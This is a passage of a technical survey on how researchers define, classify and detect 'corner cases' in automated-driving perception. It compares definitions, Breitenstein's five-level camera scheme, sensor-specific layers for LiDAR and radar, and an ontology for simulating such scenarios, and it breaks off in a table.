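In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied nine kinds of change to road images, including fog, rain, blur, contrast and rotation. They checked whether a network's steering angle stayed close to its value for the original image, as it should when only the light or weather changes. They found thousands of errors in three of the best networks from a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. They compare these errors to logic bugs in ordinary software, except that developers usually fix them by adding the images that caused them to the training data.

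DeepXplore misses mistakes that all the networks it compares have in common, and it can raise a false alarm when two networks choose different but equally safe ways around an obstacle. DeepTest misses steering errors that a network makes in both fog and sunshine.

Some authors therefore used "corner case" for erroneous behaviour and others for a rare combination of parameter values when Houben, Abrecht and colleagues surveyed methods for AI safety in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021). They chose the first meaning and defined corner cases as inputs that lead to unexpected or incorrect behaviour. By this definition, the darker image is a corner case although nothing about it is rare, while the iced road is not one for a car that copes with it.

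### Four families of definition

Two meanings do not cover all the definitions proposed for machine learning. These fall into four families, and some belong to more than one.

Under the first definition, a corner case is an input on which the model makes a mistake. Houben and colleagues, DeepXplore and DeepTest use this definition.

The second family is based on how much a situation matters for the task. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) applies this to trajectories, the paths that road users take. The same unusual movement matters more directly in front of the car than far away. Houben and colleagues group the 2019 definition with those based on mistakes, but it fits this family at least as well because it requires a relevant object in a relevant place.

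The third family of definitions equates corner cases with anomalies or novelties. Kowol and colleagues' description fits this family, as does that of Schmidt and colleagues, who treat a corner case as an input with almost no training data near it.

In the fourth family, a corner case is an example that would noticeably improve the model if developers added it to the training data. It need not be rare. This idea comes from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the recordings most worth labelling. *Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (Ouyang, Marco and colleagues, 2021) links the first family to the fourth, because it treats corner cases as incorrect behaviour but recommends that developers use them for retraining.

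To compare the families, take one car with one fixed model, and count a mistake only if the car drives wrongly:

1. A life-size plastic giraffe stands on a lawn well away from the road. The model has never seen one, and the car drives past correctly.
2. Another car cuts in sharply on a motorway. The training data contains thousands of such clips, and the car brakes in time.
3. The light is slightly dimmer than a moment ago, and the car steers towards the guardrail.
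4. A pedestrian waits at the kerb, then steps out. In the training data, about half the people who looked like this stepped out. The car assumed that she would wait.
5. A sofa lies on the motorway. The model has never seen one there, and the car does not brake.

| Example | Mistake | Relevance | Anomaly or novelty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe on a lawn | No | No | Yes | No |
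| Sharp cut-in | No | Yes | No | No |
| Slightly dimmer light | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sofa on the motorway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corner cases the car handled | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Only the sofa is a corner case under every family of definitions. Relevance-based and novelty-based definitions classify the other four examples differently because, for instance, the giraffe is rare but harmless, while the cut-in is common but dangerous. Schmidt and colleagues include similar cases in their comparison. Under their definition, a new scenario can be a corner case even if it adds no risk of collision, but a risky scenario that the training data already covers is not one. In their view, this kind of scenario calls for different behaviour, such as driving slowly past parked cars, and is not a gap in what the model has seen.

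Several of these judgments depend on details. If the test were whether the model labels objects correctly, the giraffe would probably count as a mistake. The dimmer image looks ordinary to a person, but a program that measures novelty might flag images that DeepXplore has altered pixel by pixel, because they may be statistically unusual in ways people can't see. More recordings would not help with the pedestrian if they showed the same even split, but they would if they revealed a cue the model had missed, such as where she is looking.

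The bottom row shows that the same car on the same five drives handled none, a quarter or half of its corner cases, depending on the family. The share handled is always zero under the first family, for the same reason as with Koopman, Kane and Black's edge cases.

### Usage since 2024

Recent authors increasingly treat "corner case" and "edge case" as synonyms, but they disagree about what the terms mean. In their survey, Rahmani and colleagues found no unified definition of an edge case. They explain the distinction between one parameter and several, but cover both kinds together because the literature uses the words interchangeably. Marcel Sonntag is an author of both this survey and the 2023 paper that drew the distinction. Rahmani and colleagues do object to using "anomaly" as a synonym, since they regard anomalies as only a subset of edge cases.

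Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) went further in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, describing corner cases as the highest-risk data and searching for "edge case", "dangerous scenario", "traffic violation" and "safety violation" as related terms. They kept 110 studies from 1,673 search results. A search like this would find work on the sharp cut-in but could easily miss work on harmless novelties, so the two surveys' counts do not cover the same field.

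Two papers from autumn 2026 show that the disagreement persists. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), which introduces a path-planning benchmark, uses "corner case" for everything from changes in sensor data to unusual objects and dangerous interactions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) defines edge cases as statistical outliers on the boundary of the operational design domain. It treats danger separately, so a critical scenario can be either typical or an edge case. The cut-in would be a corner case under the first paper's usage but a typical, critical scenario under the second's.

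Standards writers have made more progress. In 2021, participants in an EU workshop on edge cases concluded that work on common terminology had to continue (ARCADE, 2021). They saw one group trying to deduce edge cases through systematic analysis, and another that considered them unforeseeable by definition and looked for them by monitoring cars on the road. BSI agrees with Vater and colleagues that an edge case involves one parameter and a corner case several. DIN SAE also requires at least two parameters for a corner case, but allows an edge case to involve more than one. Many researchers ignore the distinction. In 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *Glossary*, an EU list of terms for automated driving, still had no entry for "corner case". The related EU vocabulary lists "triggering condition" under the heading "Current consensus".

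## Five levels of corner case in camera images

Breitenstein and colleagues accepted the 2019 definition and focused on classifying the cases. Their 2020 paper, *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, divides corner cases into five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. Their 2021 paper, the source of the bear and the fallen tree, gives three or four examples of every subtype, in enough detail for a team to stage them. They also recommend a way of detecting each subtype.

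The scheme covers only cameras, but *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extended it to LiDAR and radar.

### What is unusual at each level

A single image can show a corner case on any of the first four levels. The fifth, the scenario level, covers events that only a sequence of images can show, such as a person stepping out from behind a trailer.

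| Level | Subtype | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Global outlier | The values of many or all pixels | Overexposure at the end of a tunnel; an oncoming car's badly adjusted headlights; the setting sun |
| Pixel | Local outlier | The values of one or a few pixels | Dead pixels after the camera fell down; dirt or a leaf on the windscreen |
| Domain | Domain shift | The general appearance of the surroundings | Piles of snow; countryside, for a system trained in cities; driving on the left in Britain; a dark, rainy street with a lot of oncoming traffic |
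| Object | Single-point anomaly | An object of a kind that was not in the training data | A bear; a wheeled walking frame or crutches; the shadow of a hidden pedestrian |
| Scene | Collective anomaly | The number of familiar objects | A demonstration; a rush-hour traffic jam; a construction site with many extra signs |
| Scene | Contextual anomaly | The location of a familiar object | A fallen tree on the street; traffic cones left after an oil spill; a car parked on the pavement |

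The terms point, contextual and collective anomaly come from general data analysis. In a weather record, 60 °C is a point anomaly because no context makes it normal. In Germany, 25 °C is normal in July but a contextual anomaly in January. Thirty days at exactly 12.0 °C are a collective anomaly, although each day alone is normal.

Every driving network is trained to recognize people, but people can still be corner cases at both the object and the scene level. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues classify a pedestrian in a costume as a single-point anomaly, which is an object-level case. A crowd filling the street for a demonstration is a collective anomaly, which belongs to the scene level. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), a paper on machine-readable descriptions of corner cases, also assigns people pictured on a billboard to the scene level, presumably because the figures are familiar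 and only their location is odd. A car should stop for the demonstration and ignore the billboard, so the level alone does not determine how it should react.

Two of the domain examples fit their level loosely. Driving on the left barely changes how a single image looks, and developers often mirror training images already to get more data. Driving on the left matters much more to prediction and planning, because oncoming cars come from the other side. The dark, rainy street combines a domain shift with dazzling headlights, which would be a global outlier on their own, and perhaps an unusual number of cars.

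### Five kinds of detector

Breitenstein and colleagues distinguish five kinds of detector, all built on neural networks. Most of them learn what ordinary driving looks like and flag anything that differs from it.

Reconstruction methods usually rely on an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its own input. If it was trained only on ordinary images, it should rebuild a street well and a bear badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image can serve as the score.

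Prediction methods, such as the 2019 detector, apply the same idea to the next frame of a video.

Generative methods are closely related to reconstruction methods. Many pair a network that creates images with a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell created images from real ones. The score can then use the discriminator's output or the distance between the created images and the training data. Breitenstein and colleagues also class the image-resynthesis method of Lis and colleagues as generative.

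Confidence scores measure how sure the network is. Suppose a segmentation network gives a pixel on the bear a probability of 0.40 for "person", 0.35 for "vegetation" and 0.25 for everything else. A program that marks a pixel as unknown when its highest probability is below 0.60 would flag it. But if the network gave "person" 0.95, the program would miss the bear. This thresholding is a form of post-processing, which leaves the network's training unchanged. Other confidence scores are learned during training, for instance through an extra output that estimates the network's confidence.

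Bayesian scores estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. One technique, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with random parts switched off. Another, the deep ensemble, compares several separately trained networks. If the answers for the same pixel vary between "person", "rider" and "vegetation", the uncertainty is high. In their 2022 survey, *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner point out that repeated runs take time, which is a drawback in a moving car. They describe a workaround that combines the results from successive video frames instead of running the network repeatedly on one.

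Feature extraction uses a network to turn an image into a list of numbers that describe it. A classifier can sort these lists into categories such as "overexposed" and "normal". Another method fits a sphere around the lists from normal images and flags any new image whose list falls outside it.

### Which detector for which level

Breitenstein and colleagues recommend different methods because the subtypes demand different knowledge:

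| Subtype | Recommended method | Train the detector on corner cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Global outlier | Feature extraction | Yes |
| Local outlier | Prediction | Yes, with simulated faults |
| Domain shift | Generative measures of the difference between domains | No |
| Single-point anomaly | Confidence scores, generative methods | No |
| Collective anomaly | Counting the objects that a network finds | No |
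| Contextual anomaly | Bayesian confidence scores | No |
| Scenario-level cases | Prediction | No |

Overexposure affects much or all of the image and does not vary much, so a binary classifier can learn to detect it from examples, but few driving datasets label it. At a tunnel exit, the same image can be too bright in the middle and too dark at the sides. Breitenstein and colleagues suggest training one network to detect both overexposure and underexposure.

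Dead pixels are easy to simulate, so developers can add them to training images and treat them as one more class. Prediction also helps detect faults because they stay in place as the rest of the image moves. When the car drives forward, a dark spot on the road should drift towards the bottom of the image, so a spot that stays at the same coordinates for 50 frames is probably on the sensor or the windscreen.

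For domain shifts, they want a trustworthy measure of how different two sets of images are. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner describe one that Löhdefink and colleagues built in 2020. The researchers train an autoencoder on one dataset and record how well it rebuilds each image, as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. They then compare the distribution of these ratios with the distribution for new images, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. If every ratio were 4 decibels lower on the new images, the distance would be 4. The distance closely tracked the loss in segmentation quality on the new images, which makes it useful as a warning. However, it needs a batch of images, so it can't detect a shift from a single frame, such as the first one after a tunnel.

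At the object level, the aim is to find "unknown unknowns", objects whose classes are missing from the training data. The detector should mark the pixels these objects occupy, which it can do using confidence scores. Breitenstein and colleagues consider plain reconstruction less informative for this task.

Scene-level cases contain only familiar classes, so high uncertainty about an object's class is no longer a reliable sign of a corner case. One proposal for detecting collective anomalies is to count the objects in each class. Breitenstein and others later built such a detector, the first for collective anomalies according to Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner. It learns the usual number of objects per class from a reference dataset and gives each image a signed score for how far its counts differ from the usual ones. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a quarter of ordinary images show no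 pedestrians, half show two and a quarter show four. An image with 40 pedestrians scores +38, its average difference from the ordinary images, and an image with none scores −2. Someone still has to decide which scores count as anomalous.

The recommendation for contextual anomalies is more tentative. A Bayesian network may be uncertain about a tree lying across a lane, because its training images showed trees only beside roads. Breitenstein and colleagues also suggest giving the detector prior knowledge of where each class usually appears. They doubt that feature extraction alone can capture a whole street scene.

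The detectors also produce different kinds of output. The natural output is one label per image for overexposure, a set of pixels for a bear, and one marked object for a misplaced car. For a scenario, the output also includes a point in time. An engineer who wants to know whether a video contains any corner case needs to combine these outputs. Breitenstein and colleagues mention averaging as an option but do not define a combined score.

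### The case against training on examples

Breitenstein and colleagues advise against training detectors on recorded corner cases at the domain level and above. On the object level, they call training on examples "self-defeating", since a network trained on bears and lost cargo learns to find similar things and may miss a sofa. Similarly, a domain detector trained on city streets as normal and snow as abnormal may not do as well with fog. Dangerous scenarios also pose a practical problem, because nobody can safely record every way a person might run in front of a car.

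The warning applies to the detector. The perception network can still learn from corner cases, as the one trained by Kowol and colleagues did.

Researchers have followed the advice only in part. Of the 25 camera methods that Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner list, seven need anomalous data for training. Others create artificial anomalies. JSR-Net pastes patches of noise or pieces of the image onto the road and labels them as anomalous. NFlowJS generates patches near the boundary of the training data and trains the network to produce uncertain predictions for them. In 2022, without using any real anomalies, NFlowJS led three benchmarks for detecting road obstacles.

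That result is consistent with the warning, since a detector found real obstacles without needing examples of them. It does not show that such examples do harm, and Schmidt and colleagues note that several more recent segmentation methods still rely on unusual objects during training to improve their uncertainty estimates. A fair test would train one detector on some kinds of obstacle and another on ordinary driving alone, then compare them on kinds that neither had seen.

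### Does detection get harder from level to level?

According to Breitenstein and colleagues, the levels run from pixel to scenario because the "theoretical complexity" of detection typically increases in that order. The survey by Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner repeats this. The order is plausible because detection requires more information at each level. Detecting a dead pixel requires information about brightness values, and detecting snow requires information about what streets usually look like. Flagging a bear requires a list of known classes, and flagging a traffic jam also requires the usual number of objects in each class. Detecting an unusual scenario requires, in addition, information about how events normally unfold.

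But the 2021 paper does not measure difficulty. An experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, designed for another purpose, gives some evidence. They trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes and averaged its internal features over each image. Their detector rated a new image as more unusual if few training images had similar averages. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random unusual image as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so 50% is chance.

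| Unusual images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bad weather and night (ACDC dataset) | 99.9% |
| Another car's recordings, a small shift (A2D2 dataset) | 99.9% |
| Streets in India | 99.8% |
| Cityscapes with rain | 99.1% |
| Cityscapes with dense fog | 98.5% |
| Cityscapes with medium fog | 87.2% |
| Cityscapes with light fog | 67.8% |

All of these are domain shifts, yet the results range from nearly perfect to not much better than chance. The detector found the small shift as easily as the move to India, which suggests that it may be partly detecting a change of camera. Schmidt and colleagues also suspect that camera differences influenced the scores. The foggy images avoid this problem because they are Cityscapes images with added fog.

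Light fog was hard to detect but had little effect on segmentation. One network scored 75.8 out of 100 in light fog and 68.5 in dense fog. It matters little if a detector misses fog that doesn't impair the car's perception.

Next, the researchers covered parts of the images with white boxes to imitate a sensor fault, which belongs to the level that is supposedly easiest to detect. Boxes covering more than about 12% of the image were always detected, but those smaller than 0.7% could not be detected reliably. In a Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, 0.7% is about 14,700 pixels, so a single dead pixel is far below that limit. Averaging over the whole image probably dilutes small faults. A detector trained on simulated dead pixels, as Breitenstein and colleagues recommend, might find them easily.

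The choice of method made an even bigger difference. When Schmidt and colleagues instead averaged the network's uncertainty over all pixels, AUROC for the Indian streets fell from 99.8% to 9.5% with one network, U3HS, so the network was usually more certain about the Indian images than about those from Cityscapes. Yet the same network can pick out an unknown bear by its uncertainty, because its designers built it to find local anomalies. This is good evidence for matching detectors to levels and against the idea that each level has a fixed difficulty.

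The levels also have no common scale for comparison. On the object level, the two networks achieved an average precision of 55.8% and 66.6% in marking obstacles on the road. Average precision here measures how well a detector finds obstacle pixels, whereas AUROC in the table measures how well it ranks whole images. The object-level figures therefore don't confirm the ordering of the levels, even though they look worse than most in the table, as the ordering would imply.

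### Traffic jams, parked cars, cones and shadows

Schmidt and colleagues base their objection to counting a traffic jam as a corner case on jam-only systems from BMW and Daimler. These are Level 3 systems, which drive without constant supervision but can ask the driver to take over. For a jam-only system, an empty motorway would be the scene with an unusual number of vehicles.

The objection is stronger against the example of a traffic jam than against the category. A collective anomaly is an unusual or unseen number of familiar objects, so a counting detector with jams in its reference data wouldn't flag a jam. The example is weak even for cars that haven't learned from jams, because rush hour comes every working day and Breitenstein and colleagues describe corner cases as departures from normal traffic. A queue of crawling cars is also easy to predict, so it would not meet the 2019 definition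 that they adopt. A demonstration is a better example because it departs from normal traffic and is harder to predict.

The catalogue lists a car parked on the pavement as a contextual anomaly, but this is common in many cities. Schmidt and colleagues add that whether it is a corner case depends on the model. A model that has learned to expect cars only on roads may treat the car like an unknown object. If the model recognises cars wherever they are, the scene is not a corner case for it. An annotator can't tell from the image which is true.

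A small car parked at right angles to the kerb to fit into a tight space can look at first as if it is pulling out. Breitenstein and colleagues list this case as a novel scenario, a different level from the car on the pavement, because it takes further images to tell that the car is parked. In a single image it would also be a familiar object in an unusual position.

The level assigned to the traffic cones depends on the network's list of classes. Breitenstein and colleagues treat them as familiar objects in an unusual place, which requires a network trained to recognize cones. The 19 classes of the Cityscapes benchmark do not include them, so for a network trained on those classes a cone is an unknown object and therefore a single-point anomaly. Adding a cone class would move it from the object level to the scene level. Whether the location is unusual is also debatable, since cones belong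 wherever something is wrong with the road. The car should steer around the spot even though the oil is no longer visible, so a network trained to interpret cones would be more useful than a detector that only flags something strange there.

The shadow of a pedestrian still hidden behind a wall is the hardest example to defend. The catalogue lists it as a single-point anomaly, but pedestrians are a known class and the shadow is not a new kind of object. A segmentation network should correctly label the shadowed ground "road" with high confidence. The confidence scores recommended for this level would therefore give no warning, or would give one for every dark shadow if engineers made them sensitive enough. Because the danger lies in what the pedestrian does next, the shadow would fit better at scenario level, where Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues place a pedestrian briefly hidden by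 a turning car.

Researchers also disagree about cases much plainer than shadows. Lost and Found is a dataset of small obstacles on the road, such as lost cargo. The survey by Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner covers 11 camera methods tested on versions of it, and lists six under the object level and five under the scene level. Both levels are reasonable, since a cardboard box can be an unknown object or a familiar object in the wrong place. The choice affects conclusions about the field. The survey finds that current methods are especially good at contextual anomalies on the scene level, but only two of the seven camera methods it lists for these anomalies would remain if the five tested on Lost and Found moved to the object level.

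## Sensor, content and temporal layers for camera, LiDAR and radar

The five camera levels do not cover a broken mirror in a LiDAR or interference from another car's radar. To cover such cases, Heidecker and colleagues defined each level for LiDAR and radar and grouped the levels into layers. The sensor layer contains corner cases that arise in the measurement itself, the content layer contains those that a single image or point cloud can show, and the temporal layer contains those that appear only over time. They also added a method layer for corner cases caused by the model.

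### What replaced the pixel level

The domain, object and scene levels make up the content layer, and the scenario level makes up the temporal layer. Two levels in the sensor layer replace the pixel level, since LiDAR and radar don't produce pixels. The hardware level covers damaged or broken components, and the physical level covers physical or environmental influences on an otherwise working sensor.

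The sensor layer sorts cases by cause, whereas the pixel level sorted them by how much of the image was affected. A dead pixel and a leaf on the windscreen were both local outliers, but now the dead pixel belongs to the hardware level and the leaf to the physical level. This is more useful to an engineer, because a wiper can remove the leaf but can't fix the dead pixel. The old subtypes can still add detail. For example, Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues describe low-sun glare as a physical-level global outlier.

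The scheme has one example or more for almost every combination of sensor and level:

| Level | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixel | Broken mirror | Low voltage |
| Physical | Dirt on the lens | Black cars disappear | Interference |
| Domain | Move from Europe to the USA | Different shape of road markings | Snow or rain |
| Object | Animal | Dust cloud | Lost object |
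| Scene | People on a billboard | Sweeper cleaning the pavement | Tree on the street |
| Scenario | Person breaks a traffic rule | Same | Same |

Many LiDARs steer their laser with a moving mirror, so a broken mirror leaves part of the surroundings unmeasured. A black car absorbs most of the laser light, so its reflection may be too weak to detect. Road markings are flat, but they still show up in the data because paint usually reflects more laser light than asphalt. A dust cloud can reflect enough light to produce a cluster of points that looks like a solid object.

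The same event can be a corner case for one sensor and not for another. A camera may detect people pictured on a billboard, while the LiDAR measures a flat panel. A level therefore describes an event as one sensor records it, so a car with three types of sensor may need three labels for the same event.

Only the scenario level has one entry shared by all sensors. This makes sense if the software has already turned the measurements into a list of road users and their movements, since a person who walks through a red light breaks the rule whichever sensor tracked them.

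### Weather and light in two levels

Weather and light have no separate layer. Cases involving them can fit the physical level, which covers environmental influences on a sensor, or the domain level, which covers changes in location or environment, so the definitions alone don't always show where a case belongs.

Published examples settle a few cases. For cameras, Breitenstein and colleagues put snow-covered streets in the domain level, *One Ontology to Rule Them All* does the same with sudden fog, and low-sun glare is a physical-level case. For radar, Heidecker and colleagues list snow and rain under the domain level. The rest of this table applies their definitions:

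| Cause | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Domain if it changes how the street looks; physical if it hides objects completely | Physical, because droplets weaken and scatter the laser pulses | Hardly affected |
| Low sun | Physical if it overexposes the image; domain if it only brings long shadows and orange light | Slightly affected at most | Not affected |
| Snow | Domain if it covers the street; physical if flakes stick to the lens | Physical if falling flakes reflect the pulses; domain if snow hides kerbs and markings | Domain; physical if it covers the sensor |

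Cold weather adds a third level for radar, because Heidecker and colleagues list low temperature as a hardware-level cause. Winter weather could therefore cause three problems at once: a hardware problem from the cold, a physical one from snow on the radar's cover and a domain shift from the snow around it.

For a camera in fog, even a single image can contain both levels. In the standard model of fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance:

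c(d) = c(0) · e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance in metres, c(0) is the contrast in clear air, and β describes how dense the fog is. If visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. Suppose a pedestrian is 60 grey levels darker than the background in clear air. In this fog, the difference is 24 grey levels at 30 metres, 3 at 100 metres, and less than one at 150 metres. A camera that records whole grey levels can't reliably show a difference of less than one.

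In fog, a pedestrian 30 metres away is still in the camera image. If a network fails to detect her, the failure is a domain shift, and training on foggy images may help. At 150 metres the image contains almost no trace of her, so training won't help, and the car needs another sensor or a lower speed. Glare can also erase her from the image by saturating the camera. If the brightest value a pixel can record is 255, a pedestrian who would have measured 300 and a background that would have measured 400 are both recorded as 255.

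LiDAR reaches this point sooner, because its light crosses the fog twice. If the fog weakens the laser as much as visible light, the reflection from an object 50 metres away has e^(−2 · 0.03 · 50), or 5%, of its strength in clear air.

This difference is a good reason to keep two levels, but it depends on how much information remains in the data, not on the type of weather. Rain that absorbed a radar's signal would therefore belong to the physical level, although Heidecker and colleagues list rain under the domain level. Schmidt and colleagues avoid the problem by treating shifts in weather and lighting as "co-variate" corner cases, which change how the data look without adding a new kind of object.

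The split also affects which studies a survey includes. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner wanted to cover only "natural, external" corner cases, so they left out the whole sensor layer. That makes sense for a dead pixel, but it also excludes glare from low sun, which is natural and external. Their survey does include fog, as a domain shift.

### Schemes with a separate place for the environment

Later extensions of the layers added detail to the temporal and method layers but did not create an environment layer. The idea is older than the layers themselves, however. The German research project PEGASUS developed a model for describing driving scenarios, which now has six layers. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023), a survey, lists them as follows:

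1. The road.
2. Traffic infrastructure.
3. Temporary changes to the first two, such as construction sites.
4. Objects, such as cars and animals.
5. Environmental information, such as weather and light.
6. Digital information, such as available communication networks.

The PEGASUS layers, unlike those of Heidecker and colleagues, describe everything in a scenario, including what is normal. Fog, for example, always belongs to the fifth layer, whichever sensors the car has and whether or not the fog causes trouble.

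Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, combine the six layers with a separate "Sensor Level" for properties such as range, resolution and mounting position. They can then classify an influence on the radar by both its source and the sensor property that makes it matter. They treat snow on the sensor as weather and physical damage as part of the Sensor Level.

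A radar's narrow vertical field of view makes height hard to judge, so a bridge over the road can look like an obstacle on it. In recordings by comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems, automatic emergency braking activated ten times when the human driver did not intervene, and overhead structures triggered two of those activations. A second coordinate helps classify such a case. Scholtes and Eckstein can describe it as infrastructure combined with the radar's vertical opening angle. In the scheme of Heidecker and colleagues, the physical level fits best, but only loosely, because the radar isn't broken and the bridge is a familiar object in its usual place.

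The most detailed recent scheme with an environmental category covers sensor faults. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort faults in cameras, LiDAR and radar into five categories:

- Hardware faults are physical or electrical defects in the sensor.
- Environmental faults come from outside. They disturb the signal or put stress on the hardware.
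- Calibration faults make the sensor's settings or its assumed position inaccurate.
- Software faults occur in the programs that process the sensor's signal.
- Synergistic faults combine several causes.

Possenti and colleagues connect the environmental category to ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a defect, and connect hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262. The physical and hardware levels used by Heidecker and colleagues mostly divide cases the same way. A radar impaired by cold is an exception. Heidecker and colleagues would call this a hardware case, whereas Possenti and colleagues count outside stress on the hardware as environmental.

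Calibration and software faults don't fit neatly into either level of the sensor layer. If a camera's clock runs 0.1 seconds behind the LiDAR's in a car travelling at 50 km/h, the positions the two sensors give for a parked car ahead will differ by about 1.4 metres. No component is broken, and no outside influence causes the error. The table also has a separate column for each sensor, whereas this error involves both.

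Other schemes draw the boundary differently. *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark for LiDAR perception, distinguishes severe weather, external disturbances such as dust, and internal sensor failure. It classifies a missed black car as an internal failure, whereas Heidecker and colleagues treat it as a physical influence on a working sensor. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025), which searches driving recordings for rare events, puts weather, lighting and "sensor fidelity" into a single layer. It therefore tags rain and raindrops on the lens in the same layer, which makes searching easier but doesn't show whether the image is still usable.

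Two testing schemes also treat the environment separately. *AgentDrive* (2026) combines types of driving situation with a separate list of environmental conditions, including sandstorms and blinding low sun. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) comes closest to a classification of corner cases, and makes weather and lighting one of its ten categories. Each of its 112 test cases pairs the response of a driver who understands the context with the mistake a system that only matches patterns would make. Its categories describe what can confuse the car, but not which sensor is affected or how.

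A separate environment layer makes a test drive simpler to describe, because fog is recorded only once. An engineer diagnosing a failure also needs to know how the fog affected each sensor, which is recorded at the physical and domain levels. For radar, Scholtes and Eckstein use both the environment layer and these levels.

### A corner case as a machine-readable description

Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues wanted to combine the two kinds of information in a machine-readable description. Their sketch for a winter scene with glare first gives the level and type of corner case, then lists a low sun over the road, poor visibility, an oncoming vehicle in the other lane and a pedestrian ahead crossing from left to right.

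Developers could use such descriptions to find which corner cases a dataset lacks, then record or simulate them. A description can also keep a pedestrian's entry while a turning car hides the pedestrian, changing only the entry's "visible" value from true to false.

To simulate a scene described as having "low sun", a simulator needs the sun's exact position. *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, by Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, supplies this kind of detail through an ontology, a formal vocabulary that specifies which kinds of thing exist in a field and how they can be related. It contains 100 classes, such as "Vehicle" and "Pedestrian", and 67 predefined individuals, which are specific members of those classes, such as a default self-driving car. Another 53 properties link individuals to one another, and 44 link them to values such as numbers. The ontology uses 683 axioms to connect these parts.

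Most of the ontology's classes come from OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for describing driving scenarios in simulators. The others describe the corner case category, using layers from Heidecker and colleagues and the levels within them from Breitenstein and colleagues. None of the 13 earlier driving ontologies that the researchers compared included corner case categories.

A designer doesn't have to edit the ontology directly. They write a short script, and a program creates the necessary individuals and links. For a car that drives into fog, the script works like this:

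1. It loads the default car, which has cameras attached, and the default weather.
2. It places the car at a starting position and gives it a speed.
3. It sets a trigger that fires when the car has travelled a certain distance.
4. It defines a second environment by the position of the sun, the fog, the precipitation, the time of day and the condition of the road.
5. It creates an action that switches to this second environment when the trigger fires.
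6. It puts the action inside the nested units that OpenSCENARIO requires (event, manoeuvre, manoeuvre group, act, story and storyboard) and saves the result.

The finished description has 94 individuals, 67 of them defaults and 27 new. Another program converts it into an OpenSCENARIO file, which the driving simulator CARLA runs.

The designer also enters the corner case level, here the domain level. The ontology does not infer it from the fog, although the researchers suggest automating this step in future. Running the same file with a simulated LiDAR would not change the weather, but the label might have to change to the physical level.

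### Ten scenarios and what they leave out

Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner built eight scenarios using ideas from the literature, dash-cam videos and their own experience, then combined some of those scenarios into two more.

| Category | What happens | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware level | The camera has a dead pixel | None |
| Domain level | The car drives into dense fog | 94 |
| Object level | A vending machine falls onto the road | 93 |
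| Scene level, collective anomaly | Many pedestrians run in front of the car | 164 |
| Scene level, contextual anomaly | Traffic signs fall onto the road | 111 |
| Scenario level, novel | A cyclist makes unexpected manoeuvres in the opposite lane | 94 |
| Scenario level, risky | Another car cuts in closely | 104 |
| Scenario level, anomalous | A pedestrian suddenly runs in front of the car | 95 |
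| Combined, collective and novel | The running pedestrians and the cyclist | 156 |
| Combined, novel and anomalous | The cyclist and a single pedestrian | 122 |

The last row merges two scenarios. The cyclist scenario adds 27 individuals to the 67 defaults, and the scenario with the single pedestrian adds 28. The merged description needs the defaults only once, so it has 67 + 27 + 28 = 122 individuals. Designers can therefore build a catalogue of small scenarios and merge those set in the same environment.

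The scenarios cover the five camera levels if the dead pixel stands for the whole pixel level. The researchers say they cover all corner case categories, but no scenario covers the physical level, which includes glare and dirt on the lens. A separate script that somebody has to start by hand adds the dead pixel to the images, so it isn't part of the ontology's output. The ontology covers only camera-related corner cases, so LiDAR and radar are missing.

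Possenti and colleagues' toolkit could fill part of this gap. Its 94 routines add faults to sensor data, 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar, each at four levels of severity. The toolkit labels every altered frame with the category of fault, the affected part of the sensor and the severity. Possenti and colleagues demonstrate the routines on real recordings from the Boreas dataset, so using them with the ontology would still require connecting them to the simulator.

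The ontology allows any object in principle, but the researchers were also limited to CARLA's existing library because technical problems kept them from importing new 3D models. This restriction is awkward for the object level, where the aim is to show a network something it has never seen.

The researchers checked that the descriptions became valid files and that the simulator ran them correctly. They hope that training on such scenarios will make networks more robust, but they didn't train or test a network on them.

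## Corner cases that unfold over time

Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner labelled their simulated events "risky", "novel" or "anomalous". These labels come from Breitenstein and colleagues, who use them to divide the scenario level. The label depends on whether the training data contained similar events and whether the event could end in a collision.

### Seen or unseen, dangerous or harmless

| | Similar events in the training data | No similar events in the training data |
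|---|---|---|
| **Could end in a collision** | Risky scenario: overtaking a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane | Anomalous scenario: a person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |
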